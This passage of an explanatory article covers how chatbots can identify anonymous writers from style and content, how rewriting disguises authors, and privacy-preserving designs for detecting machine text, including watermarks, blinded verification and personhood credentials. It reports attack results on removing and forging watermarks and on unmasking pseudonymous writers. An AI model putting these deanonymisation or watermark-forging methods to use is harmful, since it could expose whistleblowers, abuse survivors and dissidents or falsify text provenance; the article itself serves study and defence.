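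The model's stated confidence helps separate correct answers from wrong ones. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more. That is accurate enough to give a harasser a promising name, but with one name in eight wrong, it is far too unreliable to support an accusation. The models rarely declined to answer. The two Claude models refused most often, on under 2% of the documents.

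### Separating style from facts

Some of the texts contained obvious clues. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the public reviewers who had cited their own work, compared with 17% of the others. Its explanation for one correct attribution cited the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist argument, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. Only the spelling and syntax are matters of style, and a chatbot's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

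In a test on 34 research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of them when given only five keywords about the subject, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. The full text adds technical detail and citations as well as more of the authors' prose, so style can't explain the whole increase.

Rewriting a text gives a better estimate of how much its style reveals the author, because it changes the wording and keeps most of the content. When a model reworded a set of private peer reviews, the share that two chatbots could attribute to their authors fell from 41% to about 15%. The original wording was apparently necessary for more than half of the successful identifications. For research papers, the share fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, so the content was enough for nearly all of the successful identifications. But a rewrite can drop a revealing detail,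 which would make style look more important than it was.

### Length, topic and genre

How often a writer uses a word is hard to estimate from a short text. A word that someone uses once in every 100 words should appear 2.5 times in a 250-word letter, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, or 63% of the expected count. In 5,000 words it should appear 50 times, with a standard deviation of 14% of that count. Fable 5.2 identified the writer for 13.8% of stories under 500 words and 43.3% of those over 4,000, although there were only about 30 stories in each group. Much less text may be enough for a familiar writer, as when Claude recognised Kelsey Piper from 125 words.

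Matching two texts is harder when they are on different topics, because they share fewer facts and less vocabulary. Even some function words vary with the subject. Instructions, for example, use "you" and "if" more than a history essay does. Results also differ between communities. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a Reddit forum on C++ programming but only 13% in one on anthropology, perhaps because developers train their models on more writing about programming.

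Changing the genre can be worse. *Blogs and Twitter Feeds* reports 93.3% accuracy when both the known and the anonymous texts came from blogs, and about 99% when both came from Twitter. Accuracy fell drastically when the same method had to identify a Twitter feed from blog posts, though an adapted method raised it to 88.9%. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, also found that standard methods did worse across different kinds of site. An error rate measured on formal reports alone would therefore not apply to an employer who compares a whistleblower's report with staff chat messages.

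### Writers who have been unmasked

In 1995 *The Washington Post* published a manifesto by the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. David Kaczynski recognised his brother Ted's ideas and turns of phrase, and the FBI compared the manifesto with Ted's letters to help get a search warrant. In 1996 Donald Foster, a literature professor, compared the anonymous political novel *Primary Colors* with the work of suspected authors and named the journalist Joe Klein as its author. Klein denied writing it for months before admitting that he had.

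In 2013 *The Sunday Times* received a tip that J. K. Rowling had written a crime novel under the name Robert Galbraith. The computer scientist Patrick Juola compared the novel with books by Rowling and three other novelists. Rowling was the best overall match, and she confirmed that she had written it.

In all three cases, investigators already had a suspect or a short list. Stylometry has also produced confident mistakes. Foster attributed a 1612 funeral poem to Shakespeare but withdrew the claim in 2002. People can also fake someone else's style. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, given only their usernames. For 45% of the users most familiar to the model, it later attributed at least one of two imitations to the real person. A style match is therefore weak evidence when somebody has a motive to frame the supposed author.

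A whistleblower is in particular danger because few people usually have access to the facts, and the employer has samples of everyone's writing. A former partner may recognise an abuse survivor's pseudonymous posts without any software, because they know the survivor's phrases and history. Even an inaccurate search is dangerous for dissidents. If a method points to 100 wrong people, a court should reject it, but a secret police force may be willing to question them all. Chatbots are most likely to identify pseudonymous authors who also publish a lot under their own names, and deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned.

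### Comparing students with their past essays

Universities keep large collections of writing by named people. In 2019 Turnitin launched Authorship Investigate, a tool that compares a student's submission with their earlier work to find essays that someone else may have written. The comparison could show, for example, that a student who normally writes long, loosely punctuated sentences has handed in an essay in a quite different style.

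The difference may have an innocent cause. Students are expected to improve, and the writing of someone learning English may change a great deal in a year. A student's laboratory report and personal reflection also differ in genre. The students the software wrongly flags are therefore likely to include many who improved quickly or had help from a tutor. The profile itself may also be wrong. If a student used a chatbot for the first three essays and wrote the fourth alone, the software could flag the fourth.

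A university could use style profiles for more than their original purpose. Suppose 30 students take a course and one submits an anonymous complaint about the lecturer. If the university has their essays on file, it could look for the closest style among only 30 people, which is much easier than searching among 100,000. It should therefore rule out such searches before it starts collecting profiles. For suspected cheating, it could wait until a specific doubt arises before comparing earlier essays, as with drafts.

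### Rewriting as a disguise

People can disguise their style without software. *Adversarial stylometry*, a 2012 study by Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, found that people with no expertise could defeat several methods of identifying a text's author by hiding their style or imitating another writer's. Those methods were much weaker than today's models.

A language model makes it easier for writers to disguise their style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make their authors less recognisable but keep the meaning, then asked chatbots to name the authors.

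| Kind of text | Chatbot | Authors named before rewriting | Authors named after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 41% | 15–16% |
| Public peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

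Rewriting helped least where writers were well known. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 had rated very familiar, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers did not report this test for Fable 5.2, which identified the writers of nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, so rewriting may protect writers less against the best models.

Other research confirms that rewriting makes people's prose more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting kept the core content but reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%. Writers' personal traits were also harder to infer from the edited texts, according to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026). Neither result measures how well rewriting hides a particular author from someone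 looking for them.

The disguise has a drawback, because the strongest chatbots classify about four in five reworded human drafts as machine-written. If that rate applied to the private reviews in the table, a reviewer could cut the chance of identification from 41% to about 15%, but would probably appear to have used AI. A commercial chatbot may also add a watermark, and its provider receives the original draft.

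ICML's rules show how this can penalise honest people. Reviewers need anonymity because the authors they criticise may later judge their work. But Policy A of the 2026 conference banned language models, so a reviewer who had one reword a review to hide their style would have broken the rules. The hidden phrases would not have caught a reviewer who pasted only their own review into the model, but a post-hoc detector might have.

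An editor who receives a machine-worded tip about fraud should check the alleged facts. The wording is poor evidence that the source is lying, since a frightened employee has good reason to disguise their writing style. But when an institution needs a person's own words, as in a writing exam or a witness statement, it can't use a machine-rewritten version and has to protect the writer in another way, such as by limiting who can read the original.

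### Style profiles in data-protection law

A style profile of a named person fits the broad definition of personal data in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), although the regulation does not mention writing style. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning should apply to student essays and any profile a university makes from them.

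An anonymous post counts as personal data if someone could identify its author by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time. Work that once took an investigator hours now costs a few dollars, so the law should protect more anonymous writing than it used to.

It is less clear whether a style profile is also biometric data. The GDPR's definition includes data from technical processing of a person's "behavioural characteristics" that allows or confirms their unique identification, and the regulation prohibits using such data to identify people unless an exception applies. A style profile could fit this definition because writing is a behaviour and the profile's purpose is identification. But style alone seldom singles out one person in a large population, and the definition's examples are facial images and fingerprints. Illinois's biometric law, one of the strictest in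 the United States, expressly excludes writing samples.

If style profiles count as biometric, a university would probably struggle to rely on consent, because students who fear a misconduct case are not free to refuse. Even if the profiles don't count as biometric, the university needs a legal basis, has to tell students about the profiling, and can't simply reuse essays it collected for marking to find out who wrote a complaint. A false match is inaccurate personal data about the person it identifies, who can demand a correction only if somebody tells them about the match.

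## Detecting machine text without identifying people

A university that doesn't build profiles of people's writing can't falsely match a text to one. Some purposes don't require profiles. For example, a dean who wants to know how common AI use has become needs only an overall percentage, without names. Other purposes involve a particular text or account, but careful design can still limit what the tester, the provider and the public learn about the writer.

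### Randomised response

Survey researchers have long had to ask questions that people are afraid to answer honestly. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed letting chance disguise each answer. Suppose a university asks students whether they used AI for their last essay. Each student privately runs a program that tells them to answer truthfully 73% of the time and to give the opposite answer 27% of the time. Students who used AI then answer "yes" 73% of the time, and the others 27%. If 40% of all the answers are "yes", the share of students who used AI is about

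(0.40 − 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27) ≈ 0.28.

A "yes" from any one student proves little, because the program may have told them to say it.

The privacy level, ε, sets the two percentages. A method satisfies ε-local differential privacy if someone with the sensitive trait is at most e^ε times as likely to give any particular answer as someone without it. At ε = 1 that limit is about 2.7, which is 73% divided by 27%. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the estimate less precise.

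### One bit for each text

Han and Hashimoto turned this idea into a watermark. A green-list watermark favours certain words throughout a text, so the evidence against its user grows with every token. Their Red-Green Sequence (RGS) watermark instead classifies the whole response as green or red, so it carries a single bit however long the text is. A hash function with a secret key turns the text into a number that looks random, and the text is green if that number falls in the lower half of the range.

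The software has the model write a complete response and checks its colour. If the response is green, the software returns it. If it is red, the software returns it with probability e^(−ε), or 37% at ε = 1, and otherwise discards it and has the model write another, up to 20 attempts. If half the possible responses are green, this takes about 1.5 attempts on average and returns a green response 73% of the time.

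A person writing without the model has no such software, so nobody can randomise their text. But the hash works like a coin toss on whatever they write, and half of their texts come out green. This differs from the survey, where people without the trait said "yes" only 27% of the time. If 56.5% of a collection is green, the share of machine-written texts is about

(0.565 − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5) ≈ 0.28.

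To make mixture estimates from ordinary text, researchers need to know how people would have written without AI. This estimate doesn't require that knowledge, because human text should be half green in any style.

The formal guarantee compares the watermarked model with the same model without a watermark. For every key and every possible text y,

e^(−ε) p(y) ≤ q(y) ≤ e^ε p(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the unmarked model writes y and q(y) is the probability that the marked one does. This limits how much the mark can add to a suspicion. If a teacher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model wrote an essay, the odds are 1 to 9. At ε = 1 the mark can multiply them by at most 2.7, which gives a probability of about 23%. That is the worst case. When the model has many possible responses, half of them green, a green result raises the probability only to about 14%.

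| Privacy level ε | Machine texts that are green | Most that a 10% suspicion can rise to | Attempts per answer | Typical spread of estimates from 2,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 1.5 | ±7.2 points |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 1.8 | ±4.0 points |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 1.9 | ±3.1 points |

The last column comes from Han and Hashimoto's main experiment and gives the range containing 90% of the estimates. They mixed marked and unmarked passages generated by small open models, varying the marked share from 10% to 90%, and repeated the test with 20 keys. At ε = 1 the mean squared error was 0.0019, so a typical estimate was off by about 4.4 percentage points. Nearly all of that error was random noise, since the average bias was 0.4 points.

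A much harder test used 100 essays that all answered the same question. At ε = 2 the mean squared error was 0.0113, or a typical error of about 11 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a class in which 20% of students used the model from one in which 60% did, but not from one in which 25% did. The estimates for programming answers were worse. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, writing it again doesn't change its colour.

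### What the one-bit mark leaves exposed

The guarantee covers one text at a time. If someone posts 100 chatbot-written comments under one name, about 73 will be green, compared with 50 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of 4.6. Anyone with the key who groups texts by account can therefore identify heavy users. In surveys, people can protect themselves by giving the same randomised answer every time, but Han and Hashimoto explain that this wouldn't work here. Human texts would still be half green, so an account whose texts always had the same colour would stand out.

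The guarantee also covers only the mark. A detector such as Pangram can still examine the essay's style, and the provider still knows which account asked for the essay. Users have to trust the provider to randomise with the promised ε, whereas in a survey the respondent's own device can do the randomising.

Small edits are a bigger practical problem. Changing one word of the hashed passage produces a new random colour, so on average the text counts as human-written. If half the users changed the opening of their texts, a true machine-written share of 28% would look like 14%. Han and Hashimoto hashed only the first 50 tokens in their main experiment, so later edits would not matter, but people often rewrite an opening. They hope that private marks would give users less reason to disguise their text, but they did not test this, and ordinary edits to the hashed passage would still erase the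 mark.

The design is a few weeks old, and no provider is known to use it. It would probably not satisfy Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act by itself, because the Act requires output to be detectable as artificial and RGS is designed to prevent that for any single text. Combining RGS with an ordinary watermark would defeat the purpose of RGS. An institution that wants only a percentage could already run Warner's survey, which needs no watermark.

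### Watermarks that anyone can check

A public detector that ran on the reader's own computer would reveal nothing to the provider, but it could make the watermark easier to remove or forge. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a public detector would help attackers.

Access to a detector did not help attackers much in removing watermarks. Rewording the text without a detector already defeated the test in 70–95% of cases, depending on the watermark, and access to a yes-or-no detector raised that to 81–99%. Success at forging watermarks depended on how much the detector revealed. Attackers succeeded in at most about 1% of cases when it gave only a yes-or-no verdict, but in up to 79% when it gave a score for every token.

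A detector that people can download shows them every score, which makes forgery easier. A website can hide the scores and return only a verdict, but its operator then sees the submitted text.

Milis and colleagues propose a watermark with two keys, one of which the software picks at random for each token. The provider publishes one key and keeps the other secret, so anyone can run half the test. The two keys' scores should be about equal in genuine output, but forging the mark with the public key raises only the public score. To judge whether a gap is too large, the provider repeatedly swaps the two scores at randomly chosen tokens and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as big.

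This catches many forgeries but far from all. In the most successful attack, the forger deliberately kept the gap small, and the text passed the public test almost every time and both of the provider's tests in 45% of cases. A positive public result is therefore a reason to ask the provider for the full test, but it is far too weak to justify accusing anyone. The public test also has only half the signal, so it needs roughly four times as much text as a full-strength test to reach the same z-score.

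Cryptography offers stronger protection against forgery, because a provider can hide a publicly checkable digital signature in the word choices. But the signature needs a long text, and editing the text easily breaks it. *DHMark* (2026) describes the same conflict between authenticity and robustness to changes in the text. Milis and colleagues know of no cryptographic scheme that is robust, fast and publicly checkable.

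Some tests also need the model's probabilities, which a reader's computer doesn't have. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability*, avoid this by adjusting the watermark to how much freedom the grammar leaves at each point. They tested the method in English, Chinese and Korean. All these public designs are still research prototypes. The tools people can run privately now are open post-hoc detectors such as Binoculars. In earlier tests, Binoculars missed most text from one of the newer models.

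### Checking a text without showing it to the provider

A provider can test a text for its watermark without seeing the text or revealing its secret key. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a green-list watermark and a two-party cryptographic exchange.

To illustrate the exchange with ordinary numbers, suppose the reader's computer turns a short run of words into the number 2. It picks a random number, 3, and sends the provider 2³, or 8. The provider's secret key is 5, so it returns 8⁵, or 32,768. The reader's computer takes the cube root and gets 32, which is 2⁵. It now has the result of applying the key to its words, though the provider received only 8 and never sent the key. The real system uses a kind of arithmetic in which neither side can work backwards to the other's secret.

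The reader's computer does this for every run of three tokens, learns which are green and calculates the p-value itself. The provider also returns a proof that it used the key it publicly committed to before the test, so it can refuse to answer but can't pass off a false result. The reader can keep a record of the exchange, and anyone later given that record and the text can confirm the result without asking the provider. A student accused on the basis of such a test could have an independent expert check it.

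With the threshold set for one false alarm in 100,000, the test detected 93.6% of marked texts at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200. It flagged six of a million unmarked texts. Testing 500 tokens took 62 milliseconds, not counting network time. Marking the text lowered its quality somewhat, as the table shows for a small open model.

| Watermark | Who can run the test | Maths problems solved | Coding problems solved | False flags per million texts |
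|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.1% | 54.9% | – |
| VOW | Anyone the provider answers | 78.0% | 50.0% | 6 |
| Published neural detector | Anyone | 79.0% | 50.0% | 1,748 |
| Hidden digital signature | Anyone | 1.4% | 0% | Not reported |

The hidden signature needs about 1,000 tokens, so short answers to maths and coding problems are its worst case. Even so, a provider has no use for a mark that ruins most of a chatbot's answers.

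VOW hides the words of a text from the provider, but the provider still learns roughly how long the text is, when the request came and which account sent it. Rewording still weakens the watermark badly. People can also use test results to assemble text that passes the test, without having the key. A provider could make this harder by limiting each account's queries, but it would then have to keep track of who was asking.

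Another design, *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025), addresses only whether the provider reports its result honestly. The provider proves that it ran its secret-key test correctly, without revealing the key. A company could then no longer invent a negative result to deny producing a harmful letter. But as Luan and colleagues point out, the text is a public part of the proof, so the design suits a published article much better than a leaked memo.

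VOW uses a cryptographic exchange that already has a published internet specification, so its cryptography is more mature than its watermark. It cannot check Claude's or Gemini's present output, because the provider has to generate the text with a compatible key.

### Showing that a person is behind an account

A platform that worries about one operator running hundreds of accounts may not need to examine text. It could ask for evidence that a different person is behind each account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes privacy-preserving tools for this purpose.

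An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who has no credential yet, then signs a credential that the person keeps in a digital wallet on their phone. When a site requests proof of the credential, the wallet sends a zero-knowledge proof. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that such a proof can show that someone holds a valid credential without revealing the underlying data. To prevent duplicate accounts, the wallet can also combine a secret with the site's name to produce a code. Each person gets the same code every time they use a site but a different code on every other site, so sites can't use the codes to link a person's accounts.

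A credential doesn't show who wrote a text, because its holder can paste in a chatbot's output, or sell or lend the credential. It makes large fake networks harder to run, because an operator with 300 accounts needs 300 people's credentials instead of 300 e-mail addresses. People without the right documents or a suitable phone may lose access if a site makes credentials compulsory. An anonymous credential also doesn't hide a recognisable writing style.

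These credentials are closer to everyday use than any of the private watermarks. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money will help expand World ID, a proof-of-personhood system, across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. The system now also has tools for banks, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes software for adding such proofs to phone apps.

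The EU's digital identity wallet is due by 31 December 2026, but work remained to be done in September, as McConvey (2026) reported in *For EU consumers, trust in EUDI Wallet will need to be earned*. It is not yet clear whether the wallet will be anonymous in practice. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) questioned whether the EU could build an untraceable one. If a wallet sends the same serial number to every site, or contacts the issuer each time someone uses it, the holder can be tracked.

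Some designers want a way to identify the person behind an anonymous identity after serious wrongdoing. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes identities for AI agents in China that would hide the responsible person from every business involved and reveal that person only to a lawful authority following due process. Applied to writers, this would protect a whistleblower from an employer, but not a dissident who is in danger from the lawful authority.

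### Audits of keys and detectors

Cryptography can't show how a company runs a watermark it has already deployed. Nemecek and colleagues set out five requirements that would let outsiders check:

- matched outputs from the same model with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score
- disclosure of the watermark's settings, including whether it switches off for predictable text and how much output that affects
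- independent audits of how the provider assigns its keys
- a shared test protocol, with results broken down by language and type of content
- a common way to query every provider's detector

A provider could meet the first two on its own with little effort. Producing matched outputs takes little more than turning the watermark off for a test, and detectors already calculate a score before reducing it to a verdict. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the settings would reveal nothing about the key and wouldn't make the watermark easier to remove. Publishing scores is riskier, because Milis and colleagues found that a detector returning a p-value helps forgers about as much as one that scores every token. Giving scores only to approved researchers would be safer.

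The key audit matters most for privacy because it could settle the dispute over whether customers have separate keys. The auditor would need to see how many keys exist, who shares them and who can use them. No organisation is currently accredited to do this. An audit also covers only a set period, so a provider could create a separate key for one customer the following week. Publishing a commitment to a single key in advance, as VOW requires, would help between audits. Users could test their own chatbot answers against that key and notice if another had replaced it, though they couldn't rule out a second, hidden mark.

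A standards body or the European Commission needs to set the test protocol. The Commission can impose common rules if the voluntary Code proves inadequate. Until there is a common protocol, two providers can both report a "99% detection rate" measured on quite different texts.

### What a central verifier would learn

Puccetti describes two ways to make different providers' detectors work together, as signatories of the EU's Code must by February 2027. In one, a trusted authority runs a single public website. The site first looks for valid signed metadata. If it finds none, it forwards the text to every participating provider's detector and reports the results. In the other, several approved organisations run such services, and each might cover only some providers. This would require less of the providers, but a reader might have to try several services.

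The central version protects privacy poorly. If 20 providers take part, each query sends the text to 20 companies, and each could compare it with its stored chats. The verifier would also see who asked, when, and about what. From a week of queries, it could learn which leaked documents a newspaper was examining before it published anything, and which pupils a school suspected before it accused them. If several organisations split the work, each learns less, but a reader who tries three services shows the text to all three.

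Blinded queries could remove most of this exposure. The reader's computer would prepare a separate blinded request for each provider, and the verifier would forward the requests without the reader's name. The verifier would know who sent them but could not read the text, and the providers would learn neither the reader's identity nor the text. All of them would still learn the text's approximate length, and a verifier that colluded with a provider could link the request to the reader. Every provider would also have to adopt a compatible watermark, and no large provider is known to have done so. A verifier that opens before then should at least delete texts immediately, keep no record of who asked, and warn users not to submit confidential documents.

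### Four institutions and their choices

A university that wants to know how many students use AI should run a randomised-response survey. With 400 students and ε = 1, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether a course needs a different kind of assessment. Neither the survey nor the one-bit watermark would help with a suspicious essay. For that, the university needs drafts or a conversation with the student. If it also uses a watermark test, it should prefer one that hides the essay from the provider and leaves a record the student can have checked.

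An optional personhood credential suits a platform best. The platform could require one for activities in which numbers matter, such as voting in a poll or pushing a topic onto a trending list, and still let people without one post. A dissident could then write under a pseudonym, and an operator with 300 accounts would count only once per credential. The platform shouldn't use the one-bit watermark to judge accounts, because pooling an account's posts removes the protection the watermark was designed to give.

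A regulator that wants to measure how much public text comes from AI needs only totals. The one-bit mark would work for this if providers offered it and people didn't alter the text. Narrowing the spread from 7.2 points to 1 would take roughly 100,000 texts at ε = 1. Until then, the regulator can use mixture estimates. To supervise providers, it should require matched outputs and key audits, neither of which involves collecting what the public writes.

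Sending text to an outside detector is riskiest for a newsroom that has received an anonymous tip. The newsroom should run any detector on its own computer, even if a provider or central verifier promises to delete the text, and rely mainly on checking the facts against public records and with people who don't know that the tip exists.
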